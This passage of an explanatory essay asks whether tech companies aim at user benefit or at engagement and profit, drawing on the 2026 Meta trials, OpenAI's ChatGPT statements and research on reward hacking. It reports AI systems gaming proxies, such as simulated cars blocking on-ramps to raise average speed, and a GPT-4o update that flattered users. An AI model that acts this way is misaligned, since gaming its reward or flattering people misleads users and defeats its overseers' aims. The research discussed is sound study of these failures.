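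A kinder explanation is that Facebook may have rejected the stronger demotion because it took fewer visits as a sign that users were losing things they valued. That may have been true, since the survey answers were also a proxy, and people may call an upsetting news story bad for the world and still want to know about it. Even so, the test makes it hard to believe that Facebook's highest priority was a feed that its users thought was good for the world.

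### Goals for time spent at Meta

Court cases in 2026 revealed many more of the internal goals of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In a trial that began in Los Angeles in January, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley alleged that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 18 February. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that Lanier showed a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing users' time spent by 12% in 2016. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) describes documents with goals for the time that 10-year-olds spend on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten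 years ago.

Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026) report in *Takeaways* that a 2022 document listed "milestones" under which average time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. They also report that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mosseri had also once made teenagers' total time on the app a company goal, according to Block and Sulkin (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning*.

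Zuckerberg argued that engagement is a means to an end. He accepted that Meta used to set goals for time spent, but said that Instagram now concentrates on "utility and value". He described time spent as a proxy for Meta's performance against competitors such as TikTok. WCBI's *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta’s under-13 users and usage goals* reports that he distinguished using the measure this way from "trying to just increase time". He also denied that milestones are goals, saying of the forecast growth, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see."

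That position is coherent. A company that wanted to make a valuable app would expect people to use it more, would record the expected increase, and would worry if a rival was gaining. A company that wanted people's time for its own sake, as Lanier argued Meta did, would produce the same documents. So the dispute over whether a milestone is a goal, which Quartz also reported, could not settle much about Meta's aim. It mattered because Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram staff had no goals to increase time spent, and Fortune (2026) reports that Lanier's documents seemed to contradict him.

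The two sides also chose which documents the jury saw. In any company with tens of thousands of staff and years of email, someone will have written some alarming sentences, and a competent opponent will find them. Meta's lawyer looked for favorable ones. Duffy and colleagues note that he showed a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told Apple's chief executive that he wanted technology to improve people's wellbeing. An outsider should give less weight to both kinds of exhibit, since the lawyers would probably have found examples of each regardless of what Meta wanted.

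A company's decisions about known conflicts are better evidence of its aim. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes internal research in which teenagers said they wished they could spend less time on Instagram but couldn't stop. Nobody at Meta who had read this research could assume that more minutes always meant more value. In 2021 Instagram introduced a feature to help teenagers regulate their time. According to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), Mosseri testified in August 2026 that fewer of them used it than he had hoped and that he wished the company had fixed it sooner. An optional feature that few people use costs a company little, so a company that wanted people's time could have offered it too. Meta's delay in fixing the feature counts somewhat against the view that it put teenagers' own wishes first, though large companies also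 neglect features for more ordinary reasons.

Revenue from teenagers doesn't settle the question either. Zuckerberg estimated that they bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, so a company seeking quick profit would have little reason to target them. Parents and campaigners reply that Meta wants teenagers as future adult users. An internal document that Lanier showed, about bringing children in as "tweens" to win with teens, fits that explanation better.

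### What the verdicts and settlements add

The Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users of the risks. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports damages of $6 million, half of them punitive, with 70% of the responsibility assigned to Meta. Both companies said they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

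The jury did not have to decide what Meta wants, because a company can be negligent while wishing its users well. The punitive damages come closer to that question, since the jurors had to find "malice, oppression or fraud", but under California law a conscious disregard for other people's safety can be enough. A company that cared about its users but cared more about growth could meet that standard.

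Other cases cost Meta far more. In March, a New Mexico jury set penalties of $375 million after finding that Meta had misled users about young people's safety. A judge later ordered the company to pay another $567 million for teenagers' mental health, according to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*. Meta settled with a large group of states in August, during a federal trial in California. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the cost at up to $17 billion over ten years, and CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* at up to $18 billion. The federal judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denied the states' allegations, and Florida refused to sign because it considered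 the terms too weak.

Under the settlement, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. This sacrifices much more user time than an optional tool would. If Meta had adopted these limits unprompted in 2021, that would have been strong evidence that engagement was only a means. But in August 2026 Meta was in the middle of a trial against dozens of states, and a company that cared only about profit might well have signed the same settlement. This case resembles the last column of the tutoring table.

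Under one slightly more revealing clause, the two-hour limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms. NPR reads this as protection against losing ground to competitors. Meta is apparently willing to give up more of teenagers' time if its rivals do too. This fits Zuckerberg's claim that Meta tracks time spent largely to compare itself with others. It also fits a company that wants the largest market share it can get and will accept a smaller market as long as its share holds.

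### What OpenAI says it optimises ChatGPT for

OpenAI published its aim for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), which describes a product that helps people make progress, learn something or solve a problem, and then get back to their lives. The post rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. People who quote the post tend to leave out that OpenAI also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

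Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on four employees with access to the company's internal messages. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

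The memo does not contradict the August post. Daily active users and time spent are different quantities, and OpenAI had said in the post that it watches return visits. A person who asks one question each morning and leaves satisfied raises daily active users without adding much to time spent.

If the company values engagement as a means of helping people, the memo is ordinary management. A chatbot can't help people who have stopped opening it, and users who find it cold may move to a competitor that takes less care. A fall in daily use might also have been an early sign that the new model had become worse at something people needed. Such a company would drop the target if it learned that people were returning for bad reasons.

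There is also a good case for the other reading. The target, as reported, counts people coming back whatever their reason. By October OpenAI had good reason to know that the reason mattered, because that spring it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that brought people back more often and flattered them absurdly. Turley also called the safer model's failure to connect a problem in the message, when the company badly needed revenue to justify its valuation.

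The memo should shift an outsider's opinion only slightly, because almost every consumer technology company sets targets for its userbase, including the well-meaning ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider starts out undecided between the two readings. They think a company would set such a target with probability 0.7 if it sees engagement as a means, and 0.95 if it sees engagement as the end. The memo should then raise their probability that the company sees engagement as the end from 50% to about 58%.

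OpenAI's decisions about its chatbot offer evidence both for and against the view that it puts profit first. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, although some users complained that they had lost a friend. A profit-seeking company could have done the same despite those complaints, because OpenAI also had to consider reports of users in crisis and its own reputation. In mid-October, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. It then let users choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot, and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI may have concluded that the danger had passed and that adults should have what they ask for. It may also have wanted its daily users back. An outsider could tell these motives apart by seeing whether OpenAI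 launched a warmer version after a test showed that it raised daily use and made people worse off.

### The same promise costs more with advertisements

A company that earns its revenue from flat subscriptions gives up little by promising not to maximise time spent, because longer chats add costs but no revenue. Free users also add costs without paying anything. In August 2025, OpenAI therefore had financial reasons to want people to come back often and leave quickly, and a profit-seeking company in its position would have written roughly the same statement.

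In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for users of its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. More answers mean more places to put advertisements. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says that the company puts user trust and user experience above revenue. The wording closely matches that of the previous August, but advertising makes the commitment more expensive to keep. Keeping it would therefore be better evidence of the company's aim than before, although the commitment itself is still only a statement.

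Later posts are vaguer on this point. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), first published in February, refers back to the January principles and has its own passage on long-term value, but that passage omits the sentence about time spent. OpenAI doesn't retract the sentence there, and it would be a mistake to read much into the omission. OpenAI also says in the post that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, which shows that advertising is now meant to pay for free messages.

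OpenAI's advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August 2026, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which calls protecting people's trust in ChatGPT its "North Star". Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so revenue depends less directly on how long people use ChatGPT than it would if advertisers paid for every view. OpenAI reports that its measures of trust have stayed strong but gives no figures. A measure of trust is also an imperfect proxy, since people can trust a product that is wasting their time.

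### A company may have no single aim

Both readings assume there is one aim to find. The formula in *Inverse Reward Design* has a single w*, which is reasonable for Alice, but a company has owners who want a return on their money, managers with targets to hit, and staff who joined for their own reasons. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that an organisation's objectives are distinct from the goals of the individuals in it. Its author believes that most people at OpenAI are not there to get rich, but that revenue will always be one of the objectives that shape the company's decisions. The essay adds that the usual definition of alignment, an AI system that tries to do what its human wants, assumes that this intent is known, clear and uncontested.

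OpenAI's employees have disagreed about the company's aim for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, when Turley's side of the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, some colleagues asked why that mattered. In 2020, the staff had argued over Replika, an app that built chatbot companions on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was among those who thought the arrangement was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By 2025, the company was planning to allow it. The change could mean that OpenAI's aim had shifted, or that the other side had prevailed in the same disagreement. By then the company had hired thousands of people, many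 of them from businesses built on keeping users looking at a screen.

A similar exchange came out in the Meta trial. Experts had warned the company about Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and Zuckerberg decided to allow them without recommending them. An employee with two teenage daughters wrote to him that she respected and supported the decision but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was wrong. To say what Meta wanted in that case, one has to decide whether to count her view as well as Zuckerberg's.

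The simplest way to fit this into the theory is to let the true weights be a blend:

w* = λ₁ × w(learning) + λ₂ × w(time in the app) + λ₃ × w(profit),

where the λs add up to one and describe how much influence each camp has. The outsider then estimates the λs instead of picking a winner. This accommodates compromises such as Facebook's milder demotion. It also allows the λs to move, for example towards the growth team when a competitor is gaining.

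Even a blend may be too tidy. Say three managers at the tutoring company have to choose between spending the next quarter on better lessons, on a streak feature or on advertising, and they settle it by majority vote. Their rankings are:

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of teaching | Lessons | Streaks | Advertising |
| Head of growth | Streaks | Advertising | Lessons |
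| Head of finance | Advertising | Lessons | Streaks |

Lessons beat streaks, streaks beat advertising, and advertising beats lessons, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Although each manager has a sensible ranking, their votes don't produce one for the company, so its choice depends on which two options are put to a vote. An outsider who saw the company choose lessons over streaks would conclude that it cared about learning, and would be surprised a month later when it chose advertising over lessons.

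An outsider who suspects this should find out who can stop a launch and whether that person's bonus depends on the userbase. The tutoring company may have withdrawn its ten-second exercise only because the head of teaching won the argument. If she had left before the next decision, the 92% figure would be a poor guide to it.

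## When engagement and profit agree with the aim

Suppose the head of teaching stays and keeps winning the argument, so the tutoring company wants its students to learn. Training the chatbot on profit may still do no harm if profit and learning agree. But they can agree in several senses, and a company may check one sense while relying on another.

### Three kinds of agreement

Profit and the aim have the *same best action* if the most profitable action also does the most for the aim. They have the *same ranking* if, for any two actions, the more profitable one also does more for the aim. They show *correlation under ordinary behaviour* if, across what the product does now, actions that earn more tend to do more for the aim. Having the same ranking guarantees the other two, but a company can have either of those without the same ranking.

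Here are six things the tutoring company could do, with invented scores.

| Action | Profit | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Better explanations | 3 | 3 |
| Faster answers | 2 | 2 |
| Clearer menus | 1 | 1 |
| Guilt-inducing reminders | 4 | −1 |
| Hidden cancel button | 5 | −3 |
| Sabotage of a rival's service | 9 | −50 |

If only the first three actions are possible, profit and the aim agree in every sense, and their correlation is 1. Once all six are possible, the most profitable action is the worst for the aim. Each of the three new actions earns more than improving explanations and helps students less than making menus clearer. If the company took all six equally often, the correlation would be −0.90.

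But the company has tried only the first three actions, so its logs don't cover the new ones, which lie outside the original product domain. The correlation in the logs is still 1, and it would stay at 1 if the company collected another hundred million rows on the same three actions.

How much agreement the company needs depends on how it uses the proxy. If it is choosing between three finished versions of the chatbot, a shared best action is enough. Suppose clearer menus earned 2 and faster answers earned 1, with the aim scores unchanged. The ranking would be wrong, but the company would still pick better explanations. Training requires closer agreement because it moves through many intermediate versions and may stop at any of them, so every increase in profit should come with an increase in learning. Correlation is the easiest kind of agreement to check from logs, but it protects the company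 least.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where a system does well on its proxy and badly on the true objective. The strictest test of whether this could happen comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and an aim are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

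J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_aim(π) > J_aim(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the aim. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that raising it never lowers the aim.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, for a proxy to be unhackable, the things it leaves out must not matter more in total than any single thing it includes.

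A proxy can also safely ignore some differences in value. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely give the robot the same reward for each room. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards become hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Almost no proxy is safe once a system can also mix its actions. Suppose that, among the first three tutoring actions, faster answers are worth 2.8 for the aim instead of 2. If the company gives 60% of its students better explanations and the other 40% clearer menus, its average profit score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and its average aim score is also 2.2. Giving everyone faster answers scores 2 on profit and 2.8 on the aim. The mixture therefore earns more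 and teaches less, even though profit and the aim rank the three separate actions in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If the system can choose from all policies, including random ones, then an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the aim does, unless the proxy or the aim is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, over a set of policies with any volume, they must rank all the policies in that set identically. The result still holds if the system can choose only from policies that score close to the maximum, or only from those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets have volume.

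The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as ten frozen versions of a chatbot that a company is testing. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the aim. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so profit may still be hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable even if it departs from the true objective only by failing to reward some wonderful behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward gives no credit for this. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that developers have so far usually been able to avoid it. So the theorem is a good reason not to expect safety from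 the choice of metric alone, but it doesn't establish how likely or how large the harm is, which depends partly on how hard the company optimises.

### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the setting a designer has in mind, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with Alice's robot. It calls the ordinary behaviour in this setting the *base policy*, which for the tutoring company could be the chatbot as it works today. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation of r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.

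The base policy also sets the threshold for reward hacking, which occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves less of the true reward than the base policy did. Under this definition, a chatbot that ends up mediocre but still better than the old one has not hacked its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a later paper that uses the definition, describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

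One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But the self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a highway. Traffic on the highway moved freely, which raised the average, while the drivers on the ramps sat still.

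Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better). The last column is for systems that were also penalized for straying from the base policy's situations and actions.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Counts speed, not journey time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
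| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five tasks, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimising the proxy alone made the true reward lower than it had been under that policy. The penalty column probably somewhat overstates how well penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one that achieved the most true reward. A company that can't measure its aim couldn't choose that way. In the language-model task, the "true" reward was a larger reward model used in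 place of human judgement.

They also prove how much a correlated proxy can guarantee. Compared with the base policy, any new policy satisfies

(gain in aim) / σ(aim) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy) / σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here σ is the standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. χ² is the ratio of each behavior's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's behavior, minus one. The theorem assumes that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does.

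Suppose the tutoring chatbot currently uses each of the three harmless actions 33% of the time and guilt-inducing reminders the remaining 1%. The correlation between profit and the aim is then 0.83. The next table shows what happens if the company has the chatbot use only one action.

| New policy | Gain in profit | χ² | Guaranteed change in aim | Actual change in aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only better explanations | +0.98 | 2.03 | at least +0.39 | +1.03 |
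| Only guilt-inducing reminders | +1.98 | 99 | at least −3.33 | −2.97 |

The reminders bring in twice as much extra profit, but they were so rare that the old correlation is weak evidence about a product that relies on them. Calculating such a guarantee requires *r*, so the company would have to measure learning for at least a sample of its ordinary activity, for example with a short speaking test.

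Without the 1%, the logs contain only the three harmless actions, so the correlation becomes 1 and the square-root term disappears. A perfect correlation in the logs guarantees that a gain in profit is also a gain in learning, as long as the company only changes the proportions of things it already does. The theorem no longer covers the reminders, because the base policy never sends them.

A very high correlation also doesn't mean that the best policy for the proxy will be a good one. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth nothing. Occasionally it can enter a preparatory state, where it loses 1 point, and from there it can go on to a goal worth a large reward before starting again. If the goal is worth 20 points and the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps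 and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

A designer who knows that preparation leads to the goal might reward it with 1 point instead of penalizing it. Under this proxy, completing the rounds earns 0.21 per step, but staying in preparation forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays in preparation and loses 1 point of true reward at every step, the worst possible result. Yet for an agent that completes the rounds, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is above 0.99.

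Van Roy describes this mistake as treating a means as an end. He says it can also happen when developers learn a reward from people's choices, because people favour actions they expect to lead to something they want. In one experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, people compared short clips of play, and a system trained on their choices climbed a ladder on the way to a key but then stayed at the top. Return visits are likewise a means to learning, so a chatbot rewarded for them may keep students coming back to prepare for a conversation they never have.

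### Which way a metric pulls

Economists face a similar problem when they design bonuses for employees. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is how much the measure depends on luck. Distortion is how far the direction the measure pushes the employee differs from the direction that benefits the employer. Baker expresses it using the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

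Suppose an employee divides effort between two tasks, in amounts a₁ and a₂. The value to the employer and the measured performance are

value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε,

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ,

where ε and φ are luck. The numbers *f* describe how much each kind of effort adds to value, and the numbers *g* describe how much it adds to the measure. Treat each pair as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between them is

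cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| × |g|),

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. A cosine of 1 means that the measure pulls exactly the right way, 0 means that it pulls sideways, and a negative number means that it pulls backwards.

The cosine also shows how much value is lost to the distortion. If effort costs the employee (a₁² + a₂²)/2 and the employee doesn't mind risk, a bonus of *b* per unit of the measure will lead them to choose efforts of bg₁ and bg₂. If the employer sets the best possible *b*, the value created minus the cost of effort is (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / (2|g|²). With a perfect measure it would be |f|²/2. The ratio of the first to the second is cos² θ, the share of the possible benefit that the employer can obtain with this measure.

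Suppose the two kinds of effort in the tutoring company are teaching and reminding. A unit of teaching adds 3 to learning and 1 to usage, while a unit of reminding adds 1 to learning and 3 to usage. The cosine is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/10 = 0.6, so a company that rewards usage can get at most 36% of the possible benefit. If the reminders annoy people and each unit of reminding takes 1 away from learning, the cosine falls to zero and the company does best not to reward usage. If each unit takes away 2, any positive reward for usage does harm.

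This measure can lead to a different conclusion than the correlation in the logs. Every January, many keen students join the app. They practise a lot and learn a lot, so usage and learning rise together whatever the chatbot does. This raises the correlation but leaves the angle unchanged. A company that wants to know whether usage is a safe reward should deliberately change the chatbot and measure how usage and learning respond.

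The comparison with employees is only rough. Software doesn't need extra pay to accept a risky bonus, so noise mainly makes training slower or less accurate. The formula also assumes that each additional unit of a given kind of effort has the same effect. Sabotaging a rival would add a third kind of effort, which the angle calculated for teaching and reminding doesn't take into account.

### When a market ties profit to users' interests

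So far, the agreement between profit and the aim has come from invented scores. In a real product, it depends on what customers and other people can do when the company treats them badly. If the company's aim is to benefit its users, profit is a reasonable guide when five conditions all hold.

Users have to be able to *judge the quality* of the product, or a worse one will sell as well as a better one. They have to be able to *leave* easily, which a hidden cancel button prevents. They have to *buy repeatedly*, so that the company loses future sales when it disappoints them. The product must *not harm third parties*, because people who don't buy it can't respond by leaving. And the company has to *look far enough ahead* to care about the customers it will lose.

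The last condition is easy to put into numbers. Suppose hiding the cancel button earns an extra $6 per student this month but costs $0.50 in every later month, as word gets around. If the company values a dollar next month at δ dollars today, the future losses are worth

0.50 × δ / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.99, they come to $49.50, and the company leaves the button where it is. With δ = 0.90, they come to $4.50, and the company makes more by hiding it. The two choices break even at a δ of about 0.92. A company's δ can be lower than that because it is running out of money, or because the manager in charge expects to change jobs soon.

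Few products meet all five conditions. The table gives a rough view of four of them and leaves out foresight, which depends more on the company than on the product.

| Product | Can users judge it? | Can they leave? | Do they buy repeatedly? | Who else may bear a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant with a monthly fee | Mostly, since broken code soon fails, but security flaws can stay hidden | Usually | Yes | People whose data a flawed program leaks |
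| Language tutor with a monthly fee | Partly: a student can spot a confusing lesson but not slow progress | Yes, though they lose their streak | Yes, for a year or two | Few people |
| Social feed paid for by advertisers | Partly | With difficulty, if their friends stay | Users don't pay; advertisers do | People whom false or abusive posts harm |
| Assistant that sells life insurance | Hardly, until a claim fails | At some cost | Rarely | The buyer's family |

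Engagement and profit come closest to agreeing with the aim for a coding assistant for professionals. A programmer who uses it every day sees many of its mistakes within minutes and can try a competitor the same afternoon. The tutoring company falls in between. It would quickly lose students if its explanations were confusing, but students who feel they are making progress can't easily find out that another course would have taught them twice as much. The insurance assistant is the worst of the four, because the company makes the sale long before anyone learns that the policy was unsuitable.

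For engagement to agree with the aim, people must also use a product in proportion to what they get from it. A company can then serve them by maximising engagement. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have modelled users who don't meet this condition because their impulses differ from their considered wishes. Even a user who behaves consistently may need less of a better product, as the Bing bug showed.

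These conditions tie profit to users' interests. The profit-only tutoring company doesn't care about those interests, so the conditions matter to it only as limits on how far it can act against users and still profit.

### Profit and what owners want

Many people would say that a company's aim is whatever its owners want, and that owners want profit. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a business as its owners wish, which would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that owners' wishes should count but deny that owners always want as much profit as possible. Some shareholders pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken, and they may want their companies to make similar choices.

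In their model, a company chooses between a clean action that harms nobody and a dirty one that causes damage of *d* to other people. Each shareholder puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on damage for which they feel responsible. They vote for the clean action if

profit(clean) > profit(dirty) − λ × d.

Shareholders all agree on the clean action if it earns more, and on the dirty action if its extra profit is greater than the damage it causes. Between these cases, maximizing profit may not maximize the owners' welfare. Suppose the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage. A shareholder votes for the clean action if λ, the weight they give to the damage relative to profit, is above 50/60, or 5/6.

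The same rule applies to the tutoring table if we treat its scores as dollars and the aim as profit minus harm to others. Sabotage earns $9 and does $59 of harm, while better explanations earn $3 and do none. An owner would vote against sabotage if they gave that harm a weight above 6/59, or about 10%. The threshold is 20% for the guilt-inducing reminders and 25% for the hidden cancel button. So owners with a modest concern for others would reject all three actions, although a chatbot trained on profit would be rewarded for each.

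Friedman's position holds when owners can deal with the harm separately. If a company gives $50 to charity, its shareholders could have donated the money themselves, so the company may as well maximise profit. But some harms are hard to undo. Hart and Zingales use the example of Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about such killings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it may be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. Misleading a student is similar, because finding and compensating the student would usually cost the owners more than telling the truth.

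Owners with good intentions may still end up with a company that pursues only profit. In the $100 and $150 example, a bidder could buy the clean company for $120, switch it to the dirty action and keep the $30 difference. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and sell. Nobody has a matching reason to buy the dirty company for $150 and make it worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this asymmetry an "amoral drift". They say American law and company defences have made such takeovers much harder, but think some drift may remain because directors mistakenly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

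Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they observe that shareholders have become much more active on environmental and social issues, sometimes in ways that may reduce a company's market value. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders want only profit.

### What competition adds

Competition can help by giving users alternatives, but its effect on owners is less obvious. Suppose a company in Hart and Zingales's model can make 100 units at $6 each with a dirty method or $8 each with a clean one, and the dirty method causes $250 of damage. At a price of $10, the dirty method earns $200 more, so a shareholder votes for the clean one only if the weight they put on the damage, λ, is above 0.8. If rivals drive the price down to $7, a clean company shuts down and earns nothing, while a dirty one earns $100. A λ above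 0.4 is then enough to reject the dirty method. Competition has halved the profit shareholders give up to avoid the damage, but they now avoid it by closing the business. Hart and Zingales point out that managers and workers might see this differently, and that poorer shareholders might care less about ethics.

Competition can serve users less well when services learn from their data. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* models two platforms whose recommendations improve as users provide more data. Each user therefore has a reason to join the platform that others have joined, even if its algorithm is worse. In this model, competition does not guarantee that users get the best service available, and several stable outcomes are possible, some much better for users than others. Users are still guaranteed a fairly low minimum, which is what the best service would provide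 if it had only one user.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates competition between recommenders. Simulated users form a network and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who do better. A user linked to a defector can also ask a recommender for a new contact.

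Carvalho measures engagement by counting these requests, and the good of society by the final share of cooperators. The two conflict because users linked only to cooperators are satisfied and stop making requests. In the competitive version, users can also copy a neighbour's choice of recommender. The results are averages over 30 runs with 1,000 users each.

| Recommenders available | Final share of cooperators |
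|---|---|
| Engagement recommender only | 0.06 |
| Aligned recommender only | 0.52 |
| 90% start with engagement, 10% with aligned | 0.47 |
| 90% start with a simple local search, 10% with one of several recommenders | 0.43 |
| 90% start with a simple local search, 10% with engagement | 0.00 |

The aligned recommender, which suggests cooperators, began with a tenth of the users and ended with more than half, taking users from the engagement recommender. Society did much better under this competition than under an engagement monopoly, though not quite as well as under the aligned recommender alone. Competition also produced nearly six times as many requests for contacts as the engagement monopoly, so by that measure the market with more engagement was also better for society. Among single recommenders, more engagement mostly went with a worse result.

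This is encouraging but weak evidence. Carvalho could not train recommenders on a network of this size, so the simulation used simple rules instead, and the "engagement" recommender suggested users at random. The simulation also assumes two of the market conditions, that users can see how well their neighbours are doing and that they can switch recommenders for free. Carvalho warns that recommenders trained in a competitive market might learn to treat people well until they had won most of the users, and then exploit them.

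## What stronger optimisation and more options do to a proxy

New actions, such as the tutoring chatbot's guilt-inducing reminders, can make profit diverge from learning. The two can also diverge without any new actions if the company optimises harder for the same measure.

### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can reward a robot for only J of them, where J < L. A state *s* lists the value of every attribute. Its true utility U(s) and its cost C(s) both rise with each attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so once C(s) reaches 0, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

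The robot keeps improving its proxy for as long as it can. By Theorem 1, if the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it counts, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value if the state settles. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little without affecting the proxy, and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have settled.

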